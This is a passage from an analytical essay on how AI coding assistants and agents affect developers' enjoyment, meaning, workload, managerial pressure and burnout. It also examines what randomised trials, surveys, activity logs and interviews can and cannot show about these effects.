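| Entering deep focus, where time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 | Yes |
| Talking through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 | Yes |
| Losing track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learning new programming languages | 3.73 | 3.10 | Yes |
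| Getting feedback on code from supervisors or teachers | 3.21 | 2.77 | Yes |
| Solving problems that matter to users or the project | 4.31 | 4.00 | No |
| Writing code for tasks that feel pointless or disconnected | 2.54 | 2.94 | No |
| Solving hard problems without other people | 3.85 | 4.06 | No |

The results are unfavourable for control and for conversations with colleagues, which correspond directly to the needs for autonomy and connection. The loss of deep focus may matter even more for enjoyment. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 684 open-source developers in which about 73% said they always or frequently lost track of time while programming. By contrast, respondents reported little change in how much their work mattered to users.

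None of the 26 statements is about whether people enjoy their work or are satisfied with it. Respondents also rated working with and without AI side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for differences, and they had to rate programming without AI from memory. Some of the answers are hard to interpret. On average, respondents agreed about as strongly that they wrote large blocks of original code with AI as without it, so some of them may have counted the agent's code as their own.

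Nine other people had never programmed with AI but rated what they expected it to be like. Across all the statements, their ratings averaged 1.27 points less favourable for programming with AI than without it, compared with 0.48 points for actual users. People who fear that AI will spoil programming may therefore be too pessimistic, although these nine may have avoided AI because it suited them less.

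### Evidence that AI makes work more enjoyable

The best-known favourable figures come from GitHub's 2022 survey of early Copilot users. Between 60% and 75% of them, depending on the statement, said that they felt more fulfilled in their jobs, felt less frustrated when coding and could focus on more satisfying work. GitHub sells Copilot, and the respondents had chosen to try it. Copilot was also an autocomplete tool at the time, so the results are mainly of historical interest for developers who now delegate whole tasks.

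Later studies are also mostly favourable, but many measure satisfaction with the tool. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite a study of professional developers at one company in which 72% were satisfied with Copilot, and a questionnaire study that linked Copilot with greater satisfaction at work and less frustration. Their own participants at SAP were generally satisfied with their AI tools, but nearly half disagreed that AI made their work more fulfilling.

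In DORA's 2024 survey, heavier users of AI were more satisfied with their jobs, but this may be because happier developers were more willing to try new tools.

Researchers can deal with this problem by running experiments in which they decide who gets the tool. Vella and Blincoe cite two studies, one of them a three-week randomised trial of a coding assistant, that between them report higher satisfaction and enjoyment but also concerns about autonomy and motivation. A three-week trial can show whether people like a new tool, but it is too short to show whether they will like their job once it has changed.

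The strongest argument for AI is that it takes over work people dislike. Anthropic's staff estimated that, on average, they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this comes to about 26% of everything they did.

Anthropic's question contrasted tasks that staff would not have enjoyed with tasks that they would have, so the other 56% of their work with Claude was work they would have liked to do. That is about a third of all their work. They may have enjoyed doing it with Claude too, since using an assistant doesn't mean handing over the whole task. But if Claude had mainly been removing drudgery, the share they would not have enjoyed would probably be well above 44%.

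Anthropic also didn't report how much of the work staff did without Claude was unenjoyable. If that share was also about 44%, staff weren't choosing particularly dull tasks for Claude.

There is better evidence that developers prefer to hand over dull tasks. Mali and colleagues describe a survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues that covered five activities. They most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to delegate it. They least enjoyed writing tests and text such as documentation, and most wanted to delegate those tasks. These are developers' preferences, but an employer who buys a coding agent probably wants it to build features too.

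### Evidence that the work loses meaning

Interviews with people who use AI every day give a less positive picture. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees. The company, which sells software products and development services, had begun introducing AI about a year before the interviews. It first used Copilot, abandoned it after three months because of complaints about quality, and moved to Claude's coding and desktop tools.

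All ten software engineers described some loss of meaning or satisfaction, as did one of the three architects and one of the three testers. None of the five senior managers did. One engineer had been proud of knowing the shortcuts and finding his way around the code quickly, and now felt that these skills mattered much less. Another said that he used to be an engineer who wrote code and was now one "who prompts an AI and then reads the code". A third no longer felt that he had made the finished product.

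The first complaint is about competence, and this last one is about task identity. Making the tools easier to use would not necessarily resolve either, because neither is mainly about workload or difficulty. An engineer who misses having written the program personally will probably still miss that even if the agent writes it perfectly.

The count of ten out of ten includes anyone who expressed the loss at least once, however mildly, so it doesn't mean that all ten disliked their jobs. Alami and colleagues had set out to study the psychological costs of adopting AI. Their interviewees were volunteers, and 19 of the 21 had worked in software for at least ten years. The researchers found little opposition to AI itself. The study shows that people can accept the tools and find them useful while regretting what the tools have done to their work.

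Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, also interviewed 21 software engineers, but from several organisations. Russo uses the term "AI-induced displacement" for the ways in which AI unsettles engineers' sense of craft, identity and belonging, and divides it into six dimensions:

- how engineers justify and adopt solutions from AI
- changes in their professional identity
- conflicts with ethical and professional standards
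- interruptions to focus and flow
- changes in recognition and collaboration within teams
- loss of meaning in the work and doubts about staying in the profession for long

Much of the list also appears in the Danish study, which makes it less likely that the complaints come from one company's way of introducing AI. However, the list only classifies experiences, and 21 interviews can't establish how common each one is among developers.

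AI might also make the remaining work less appealing by comparison. Wu and colleagues' *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), which Russo cites, describes online experiments in which people did better work with AI but felt less motivated and more bored when they moved on to a task without it. The developer at the clinic's software firm might feel the same way if she built three features with an agent in the morning and had to write a difficult design by hand in the afternoon.

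The experiments, however, used short writing and idea-generation tasks, not programming. Boredom after switching tasks may pass by the next day and doesn't necessarily make someone less satisfied with their job.

### Is developers' experience "eroding"?

From their two surveys, six months apart, Vella and Blincoe concluded that developers continued to feel more productive while their experience of the work was "eroding". They asked how AI affected feedback, mental effort and flow, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant about the same. These are the results for the 94 people whose answers they could compare:

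| Effect of AI on | October 2024 | April 2025 | Gave a better rating the second time | Gave a worse rating the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 3.73 | 3.95 | 33% | 18% |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 | 19% | 29% |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 | 27% | 35% |

All three averages were above 3 both times, so developers still thought AI improved their experience overall. Only the rise for feedback was statistically significant. The falls for mental effort and flow could be due to chance, although a survey of this size could easily miss a small decline. The average of all three ratings fell only from 3.67 to 3.64.

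The evidence for a decline comes mainly from the least happy people. The share who gave at least one negative rating rose from 14% (13 people) to 27% (25 people). Flow was the most common problem. According to Vella and Blincoe's percentages, the number of people who said AI worsened it rose from about 7 to 19. They report no significance test for the overall rise, but an increase this large is probably not due to chance alone.

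The averages and the negative ratings are compatible because opinions about flow became more spread out. More people found that AI interrupted them, while others found it easier to concentrate. One respondent complained of spending less time "in the zone" because they switched tasks while the AI wrote code. A developer who mainly uses AI to get past obstacles could have the opposite experience.

"Eroding" is therefore too strong a word for developers' experience as a whole. Mali and colleagues also point out that the only significant change was an improvement. A fairer description is that AI's effect on experience became more mixed, and that a growing minority found it harder to concentrate. Even if the fall in the average flow score from 3.54 to 3.36 was real, it would mean that AI was helping less than before, not that developers were worse off than without it.

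The true trend may have been worse than these figures suggest, since people who had become disillusioned with AI may not have answered the second survey. But 82% of respondents had changed their combination of tools between the surveys, so the ratings don't show how people's feelings about one tool develop. The second survey also closed before most developers had begun to use agents. Mali and colleagues found lower ratings for deep focus in 2026, which suggests that the problem hasn't gone away, but they asked a different question of different people, so the two results can't establish a trend.

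### Making the code or having the result

The evidence may be mixed because some developers enjoy writing code, while others enjoy having the finished program. If an agent took over the writing, the first group would lose something they enjoy, and the second would get more of what they like.

Anthropic's interviews support this. One engineer had always believed they enjoyed writing code, but now thought "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". Others missed parts of the work. The differences between roles at the Danish company also fit. Loss of satisfaction was most common among engineers, who mainly wrote code, and absent among senior managers, who wrote little or none. One tester liked working with AI because it found gaps in her tests, which helped her with the part of the job she cared about.

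But a developer can belong to both types. One of the Danish architects was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" who could build prototypes for him, but he also called himself "just a prompt monkey" and complained that AI was taking away the fun parts. He enjoyed both making software and having the result, and AI gave him more results and less of the making. Many developers are probably in his position. If so, their overall satisfaction depends on how much they value each.

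The Anthropic engineer who discovered a preference for results also shows that people may not know in advance what they enjoy, although the preference may instead have changed to suit the new job. Alami and colleagues found people deliberately changing how they saw their work, for example by telling themselves that they delivered software rather than code. If developers can learn to value the result, some of the loss of enjoyment may be temporary. Others in the study had accepted that they enjoyed their work less, and some had moved the enjoyable part outside their paid work.

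Even a single task can be hard to classify as enjoyable or not. Mali and colleagues cite a study in which developers rated finding and fixing bugs as more satisfying than their work in general, while the Microsoft developers surveyed by Kumar and colleagues wanted to spend less time debugging. Both findings make sense if developers like having solved a difficult bug but don't want more bugs to solve. An agent that finds the cause of a double booking in ten minutes spares the developer four frustrating days, but it also takes away the moment when she works out what went wrong.

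Experience may matter too. In Mali and colleagues' survey, people with at least five years' programming experience rated work with AI an average of 0.64 points less favourably than work without it, across all the statements. For less experienced people, the difference was only 0.10. More experienced developers may be more attached to writing code. They also had more experience of working without AI to compare it with, since 12 of the 14 less experienced people had programmed without it for two years at most. But the ten Danish engineers who described less meaning or satisfaction included a junior with two years in the industry.

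A proper test would first ask developers how much they enjoy writing code and how much they enjoy having the result. It would then give agents to a randomly chosen half and compare the two groups' job satisfaction a year later. If the explanation is right, agents should raise satisfaction less, or lower it more, among the developers who most enjoy writing code. In the interviews, people described what they enjoyed only after AI had changed their work, so they may have chosen an account that fitted how they felt.

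How much choice developers have also matters. One Anthropic engineer was less likely to use Claude on a task the more exciting it was. Developers with that choice can keep writing the code they enjoy and hand over the rest. The Danish company didn't formally require its engineers to use AI either, yet all ten reported some loss. But it encouraged them to move up a scale of AI use that ended with agents, and an engineer who writes a favourite feature by hand may look slow beside a colleague who uses AI.

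### Happiness at work from 2024 to 2026

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks about job satisfaction in its annual survey. The share of respondents who were happy at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). It fell to 22% in 2026, when 45% called themselves "complacent" and 33% were not happy, according to *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Almost 19,000 people answered the question that year.

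These figures don't show that AI has simply made developers happier or less happy. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, the same year in which happiness increased. Happiness then fell as agents became common. Developers may have liked autocomplete and disliked agents, but many other things changed at the same time. Stack Overflow mentions uncertainty in the market. Developers who worry about being laid off, or who can't find a better job, may be unhappy at work whatever tools they use. AI may be one cause of that worry, but it would then affect their satisfaction through the job market rather than through the work itself.

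The survey also reaches different people each year, and AI may have changed which developers respond. Several of Vella and Blincoe's respondents now asked an AI tool questions they used to look up online, and searching documentation and forums was the activity that differed most in Mali and colleagues' survey. Developers who have switched to AI probably visit Stack Overflow less often, so they may be less likely to see its survey.

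This could produce a composition effect, a change in the average caused only by a change in who responds. Suppose 30% of heavy AI users and 20% of other developers are happy at work. If heavy users make up 40% of respondents one year, 24% of all respondents will be happy. If their share drops to 20% the next year because more of them have stopped visiting the site, the figure will fall to 22%, even though nobody has become less happy.

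## Workload, pace and control by managers

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62% of respondents and 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, but more respondents were unhappy in their jobs than happy. One possible reason is that employers usually decide what happens to the time AI saves, and many developers say their employers now expect more work.

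### How a faster tool can lengthen the week

The developer at the clinic's software firm used to finish four features in a 40-hour week. With an agent, each feature takes her 6.4 hours instead of ten, or 7.9 hours if unfamiliar code makes each check take 50% longer. Her working week then depends on how many features her manager expects:

| Features expected per week | Hours needed | Hours needed if checks take 50% longer |
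|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 39.5 |
| 6 | 38.4 | 47.4 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 63.2 |

If the target stays at four, she has between 8 and 14 hours a week for training, better design or rest. If her manager has heard that AI doubles output and asks for eight, she has to work at least 51 hours a week. A target of six is reasonable only if checks take no longer than before, and her manager may not know whether that is true.

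The work can also become more tiring without taking longer. While one agent runs, a developer can start another, and soon one of them is always waiting for a decision. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) reports that Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, can run four agents on four problems at once but is worn out by about 11 in the morning. Writing code by hand includes slow stretches of typing what the developer has already worked out, and agents remove many of these but leave her the decisions.

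Faster coding can also create urgent work later. In Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, Nathen Harvey of DORA said that teams using more AI were more likely to have to withdraw changes they had already released. If a change breaks a booking system, the developer has to repair it immediately, whatever her target for the week.

### Demands, resources and burnout

The job demands and resources model, which psychologists developed to explain burnout, helps explain why the same target might exhaust one developer and not another. Demands are the parts of a job that require sustained effort, such as a heavy workload or pressure from managers. Resources, such as autonomy, training and support, help people develop or cope with demands. When demands exceed resources for long enough, people become exhausted, cynical and less effective, which psychologists call burnout.

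In this model, AI can be a resource for a developer who uses it to get through tedious tests, or a demand on one whose manager checks how often she uses it.

Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026), in *From Gains to Strains*, applied the model to 442 software professionals, whom they recruited largely through 56 open-source communities. About 81% had at least six years' experience, and 90% were men. Respondents rated statements about pressure to use AI, workload, autonomy, training and burnout from 1 to 5. Feng and colleagues then estimated how closely burnout was related to demands, resources and people's attitudes to AI:

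Predicted burnout = 0.398 × demands − 0.360 × resources − 0.246 × favourable view of AI

Each quantity is in standard deviations from the average. If a developer's demands are one standard deviation above average and she is otherwise average, her predicted burnout is about 0.40 standard deviations above average. If her resources are also one standard deviation above average, her predicted burnout is only 0.04 standard deviations above average. Together, the three factors account for about 40% of the variation in burnout.

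Workload mattered more than pressure to use AI, whose separate contribution was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). Among the resources, autonomy mattered more than training. Employers who want to prevent burnout might therefore do better to set realistic targets and let developers decide how to meet them than to offer more AI training.

Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting AI increases burnout by raising job demands, and that resources soften this effect. Their model doesn't fully test either claim. It leaves out how much people use AI, so it can't show whether demands rose because of AI or for another reason, such as colleagues leaving. It does show that, among people with similar demands, those with more resources report less burnout, but it doesn't test whether demands do less harm to people with more resources.

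The link with workload also comes partly from the survey's wording, because one of the four burnout statements was about whether the respondent's workload was manageable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't establish cause. Someone who is already exhausted may view both AI and their employer more negatively.

The respondents' comments are more informative about how AI might add to the strain. One person said they were doing more work because managers overestimated how much AI helped. Another wrote that "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful". A third felt like a car built for 65 miles an hour that now went at 100 all the time. But some respondents were free to use AI or ignore it, and one of them said the work required had not changed at all.

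### Are developers working longer hours?

Two studies described in *Scientific American* suggest that some people work more after adopting AI. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied one US technology company and published their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Employees took on more tasks and worked faster and for longer hours. The company hadn't required them to use AI, but they began writing prompts during lunch, breaks and meetings. Some found their breaks less refreshing.

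Agents make it easy to work during breaks because giving one a task takes only a minute. A developer probably wouldn't start coding a waiting-list feature by hand during lunch, but she might ask an agent to do it and then spend the rest of lunch wondering whether it is working.

The second study comes from Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track how their software teams work, and covers more than 500 developers. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests after AI was introduced and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. Multitudes' founder, Lauren Peate, said that developers in interviews felt pressure to get more done, and that this seemed to contribute to longer hours.

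The rise in out-of-hours commits doesn't necessarily mean developers worked longer hours, because they were producing more code at every time of day. Suppose a developer used to make 100 commits a month, 20 of them in the evening. If her commits rose as much as her merged pull requests, she would now make about 127, with 24 in the evening. The evening share would have fallen from 20% to 19%. She might be working the same evenings and finishing more in them, or an agent might be committing code while she isn't working. Scientific American also points out that the figures don't prove AI caused the changes.

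The Berkeley study is better evidence of longer hours, but it covers only one company. Neither study shows how common longer hours have become among developers.

### Using AI to satisfy managers

Some employers have made AI use compulsory. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that the company expected everyone to use AI. Shopify would add questions about AI use to performance reviews, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. The last rule affects workload, because a team that can't show this has to do the work with its existing staff.

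A survey by the software consultancy Adaptavist suggests that many developers feel similar pressure. It covered 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports these results:

| What developers said | Share |
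|---|---|
| AI expectations mean they have to do more with fewer resources | 60% |
| AI use is becoming a formal measure of their performance | 58% |
| They use AI more than necessary to meet their employer's expectations | 52% |
| Their employer judges how much they use AI rather than the quality of their work | 47% |
| They worry about losing their job if they don't use AI | 37% |
| AI is making the job more stressful | 37% |

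Half also said they used AI mainly to show managers they were using it. Among developers who felt forced to use AI, 61% were more anxious about their careers because of their employer's expectations, compared with 54% of all respondents. The 54% includes those who felt forced, so the gap between them and other respondents must be larger than seven points.

These figures are good evidence that pressure to use AI is common, but they don't show how many employers have formal targets. A developer may feel judged on AI use because her manager keeps mentioning it in meetings. People may also blame AI for cuts that their employer would have made anyway. Adaptavist, which advises companies on how to work with software, used the results to argue that employers should measure what AI achieves instead of how much people use it.

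The survey also doesn't show that the tools are useless. The Adaptavist Group's *83% of developers are vibe coding* (June 2026) reported that 87% of 240 developers in the US and the UK said vibe coding saved them time. A developer can save time overall with an agent and still waste some of it on prompts she writes only to look keen.

The evidence that burnout is rising is weaker. Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for people who work in technology, found in its 2026 survey that burnout had risen by 11 percentage points in a year. But the survey covered technology workers in general, and the newsletter's readers may not be typical of them. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) is an October story tagged Stack Overflow, but Stack Overflow's own overview leads with unhappiness at work. A developer could be unhappy without being burnt out, for example because her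 job asks too little of her.

### Who chooses the tool, sets the pace and measures the work?

Braverman expected managers to use machines to take control of work away from the people doing it. Usage targets seem to support this, but managers who control tools, pace or measurement don't always control all three.

Employers decide which tools to pay for, though developers often have some say over which they use. In a LeadDev survey of nearly 600 people, 78% said their company had adopted Claude Code, and 50% named it as the tool in most active use. A company can adopt several tools but only one can be used the most, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of resistance. Employers can also limit developers' choices by withholding tools. One of Feng and colleagues' respondents felt restricted because the company gave only some staff access to certain tools.

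It is harder to say who controls the pace of work. Managers set targets, but nobody at the company the Berkeley researchers studied had to use AI at lunch, and Willison exhausts himself even though he chooses his own projects and hours. Some people work faster because they are excited about what they can now build. Others may do so because they fear for their jobs, and managers can benefit from that fear even if they have never set a target.

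Managers are also measuring AI use, but far more crudely than Frederick Taylor measured metal-cutting. Taylor's tests let him tell machinists exactly what to do, but a manager who counts prompts learns almost nothing about how to build a booking system. Counting prompts may be a sign that the manager can't judge the code, a problem Kraft noticed in the 1970s. A developer can meet a target for prompts by asking an agent to rename a few variables, and she still knows more about the work than her manager does.

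There is good evidence that many employers push developers to use AI and to produce more. There is much less evidence that managers have taken over the planning, which was central to Braverman's argument. Managers also supervise AI output themselves rather than leaving it all to developers. InfoQ reports that in Atlassian's 2026 survey, engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

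Some developers have gained autonomy, including the senior engineers whom Appiah interviewed. In 2025, Stack Overflow found that developers' top stated need was autonomy and trust to manage their own tasks, ahead of interesting problems and pay.

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, the share of developers who worked in an organisation of one rose from 4% to 10%, but the share who called themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed stayed about the same. Stack Overflow suggests that AI is helping developers to leave their employers and work for themselves. The rise may instead come from people who already worked for themselves and now work alone.

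Employers could remove much of the pressure that developers complain about by dropping usage targets and hiring enough people to make the workload reasonable. Unfamiliar code would still take as long to check, and someone running four agents would still have to make decisions for all of them. The tool causes that part of the strain, although employers can reduce it by not expecting anyone to run four agents.

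### Senior staff, juniors and offshore developers

Srinivasa Desikan argues that AI affects developers differently depending on their place in the profession's hierarchy. Willison is tired, but he is free to stop. A junior engineer at a large San Francisco company described himself as "basically a proxy to Claude Code" because he passed his manager's instructions on to the agent. He is closer than Willison to Braverman's worker, who carries out what someone else has planned.

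Feng and colleagues' estimates partly support this. They imply these differences on the five-point scale:

| Rating | Firms with 5,000 or more staff, compared with those under 50 | People with over 20 years' experience, compared with those with five or less |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to use AI | 1.2 points higher | No clear difference |
| Workload | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Autonomy | 0.4 points lower | 0.5 points higher |
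| Time, training and support to learn AI | 0.8 points higher | 0.4 points higher |
| Burnout | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Experienced developers have more autonomy and more help with learning AI, which fits Srinivasa Desikan's argument, but their reported burnout isn't clearly lower. People in the largest firms feel much more pressure to use AI, yet they don't report clearly more burnout. Better training may offset the pressure, or the pressure may matter less than the amount of work.

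Other surveys also find that seniority does little to keep people from worrying about their careers. In Adaptavist's survey, 57% of experienced developers were more anxious about their careers because of AI expectations, compared with 52% of those early in their careers. In the survey by Lenny's Newsletter, about half of respondents felt that AI had made them more capable, and the other half were less sure of their value. This split predicted how respondents felt about their careers better than role, seniority or company size did.

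These surveys cover people who still have jobs, so they miss the juniors whom firms no longer hire. They also provide little evidence about poorer countries, because all five countries in Adaptavist's survey are rich and Feng and colleagues don't compare countries.

Srinivasa Desikan thinks AI mainly benefits senior developers in richer countries, while offshore engineers in cities such as Bangalore are more exposed because their jobs grew out of demand for cheap code. The essay draws on more than four million Hacker News and Reddit posts and comments, and on conversations with people in the industry. But Hacker News overrepresents founders and senior engineers, and people who post in forums may not represent developers who don't.

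The argument is still plausible because offshore firms often compete on price. If an agent halves the time a Bangalore firm needs to build a clinic's booking page, the client may ask for a lower price or have its own staff use the agent instead. The firm's developers could then work faster without getting shorter hours or higher pay, even if their manager would have let them go home early.

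## What the study designs can and cannot show

Studies of developers and AI often seem to disagree because they measured different things or compared different people. Some designs can show that AI caused a change, while others can only describe the change or explain how it feels. The five common designs also differ in what they can measure:

| Design | Skill without AI | Job satisfaction | Kind of work done |
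|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Yes, if people take a test without AI | Yes, if the trial lasts long enough and asks about the job | Only if people can choose their tasks after getting the tool |
| Natural experiment | Only where people already take tests or enter contests without AI | Rarely | Yes, if the work leaves a record |
| Activity logs | No | No | Yes, but not how hard it was for the person |
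| Repeated survey | Only people's impressions | Yes | Roughly, from memory |
| Interviews | Only people's impressions | Reasons, but not how common they are | Detailed descriptions, but not amounts |

### METR's trial and its follow-up

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that randomised trials in a laboratory are better at isolating a cause, while field trials, which take place in real workplaces, are better at showing how people behave at work. The Trio trial, for example, gave everyone the same two tasks, so it could measure learning but not whether AI changes the tasks developers take on.

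The best-known field trial with developers is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal odds. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

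Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues also labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. This is good evidence of how AI changed the work within a task. But the trial couldn't show how AI changes a developer's whole job, because the developers had chosen their tasks before randomization and the tasks didn't include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs.

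When a study randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, each developer works both ways, so the study can't measure AI's effect on skill or job satisfaction. If a developer is happier at the end, researchers can't tell whether the tasks done with AI or those done without it were responsible. To measure those outcomes, they have to assign some developers to work with AI and others to work without it.

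In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave some Microsoft engineers Copilot for three weeks and asked others to work without it. They asked both groups about their energy and how fulfilled they felt. But they asked only the Copilot group how the tool had changed their feelings about work, so the finding that 66% noticed some change has no comparison group.

METR's trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks:

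| Group | Change in task time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

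The main problem was that fewer developers were willing to work without AI. A growing share refused to join a study that required them to do about half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

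The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Some participants also ran several agents at once or did other work while waiting for an agent, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might agree to take part, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

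### Misjudging time and judging satisfaction

The developers in the 2025 trial could record how long a task took. On the tasks where Becker and colleagues compared developers' self-reported times with the length of their screen recordings, the self-reports showed a slowdown of 24% and the recordings 25%. The developers misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, which they had no chance to observe.

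Developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them, which is a serious problem for surveys that ask about it. Surveys of job satisfaction don't have the same problem, because satisfaction is the worker's own evaluation. A researcher can time a developer's work to check whether she finished sooner, but has no comparable way to check whether she likes her job.

People can also prefer a tool that makes them slower. After the 2025 trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, compares AI to a button that might fix a difficult bug at once, and calls pressing it "a lot more enjoyable than the grueling alternative".

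*Beyond the Commit* (2026) describes a survey of 2,898 engineers in which 86% were satisfied with Copilot, though about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. More than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied even though it saved them over two hours a week. Similarly, before the field study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues began, the SAP developers taking part gave average ratings of 4.32 to the statement that AI made them more productive and only 2.91 to the statement that it made them feel more fulfilled.

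A developer can be wrong about whether AI made her job more satisfying, because she has to guess how she would have felt without it. So researchers should ask how satisfied she is now, ask again later, and compare her answers with those of developers who didn't get the tool.

A developer's standards may also change between surveys. Vella and Blincoe point out that someone who found AI frustrating six months ago may now have a different idea of what counts as frustrating.

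### Measuring time saved when the tasks have changed

Estimates of time saved become harder to interpret when AI changes the tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours producing four pull requests. If AI halves the time a pull request takes and she still divides her day equally, she produces four documents and eight pull requests.

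Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain. Her new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a 50% gain. The value of her work probably rises by somewhere in between. If that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The three figures move further apart as the tool improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the figures become 67%, 200% and 124%. The 200% is the gain on the new tasks, some of which the engineer might never have done without AI.

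This may partly explain the high figures in METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, carried out from February to April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR could inspect the public work of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value, and concluded that both were overstating it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may also have attracted people with unusual experiences.

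Activity records don't remove the problem. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and had an AI model estimate how long the tasks would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff spent. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

### What natural experiments and logs leave out

Natural experiments, such as Hoffmann and colleagues' study of free Copilot access and Xu and colleagues' study of the Copilot preview, don't rely on volunteers and let researchers observe many people doing real work. They are good for measuring changes in the kind of work developers do, provided the groups being compared would otherwise have followed similar trends.

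Researchers who rely on existing records seldom have data on job satisfaction or performance without AI. Yao's study of competitive programmers used contest ratings, but few ordinary developers have anything similar.

Activity logs can record more of the working day in finer detail. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (*Evolving with AI*, 2026) analysed 152 million actions by 800 developers over two years. Half the developers used an AI assistant. The AI users wrote more code, deleted more, copied more from outside sources and switched contexts more often. In a separate survey, 62 professionals reported higher productivity but little change in the other areas.

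People may fail to notice gradual changes in how they work. Sergeyuk and colleagues couldn't test this by comparing each person's answers with that person's activity, because the logs were anonymous. Developers had also chosen whether to use AI, and those who used it may have differed from those who didn't in ways the logs don't record.

Usage logs can't show whether developers mind switching between tasks. As Fan argues, the logs measure what developers produce with AI, not how well they can code without it. They also miss most of what happens away from the screen. If a developer spends an hour persuading a clinic's receptionists to change the booking rules, the log may show only an idle computer.

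### What people can report about themselves

Surveys are the simplest way to measure satisfaction, but a change in the average is much easier to interpret if the same people answer each time. Stack Overflow surveys different people each year. Vella and Blincoe followed 95 people for six months, but lost 40% of those who had answered the first survey. Those who stayed and those who dropped out were similar in experience, role and four other characteristics, but may have felt differently about AI.

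A repeated survey without a comparison group still can't separate AI from everything else that happened between surveys.

Interviews are useful for working out what to ask in a survey. Engineers whom Alami and colleagues interviewed at a Danish company said they no longer felt that they had made the product, which a survey question about mental effort would not have revealed. But interviews with a few dozen volunteers can't show how common that feeling is. Engineers may also blame AI for problems that have other causes, such as the loss of a good manager.

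### When the average changes because people leave

A composition effect, like the one that may distort Stack Overflow's figures on happiness, can also make work appear to get harder when it is getting easier. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors whose work has a difficulty of 2 and ten seniors whose work has a difficulty of 6. The firm then adopts AI, six of the juniors go, and everyone else's work becomes easier by 0.5:

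| | Juniors | Seniors | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 people at 2 | 10 people at 6 | 4.00 |
| Six juniors go, but the work doesn't change | 4 people at 2 | 10 people at 6 | 4.86 |
| Everyone's remaining work also gets easier | 4 people at 1.5 | 10 people at 5.5 | 4.36 |

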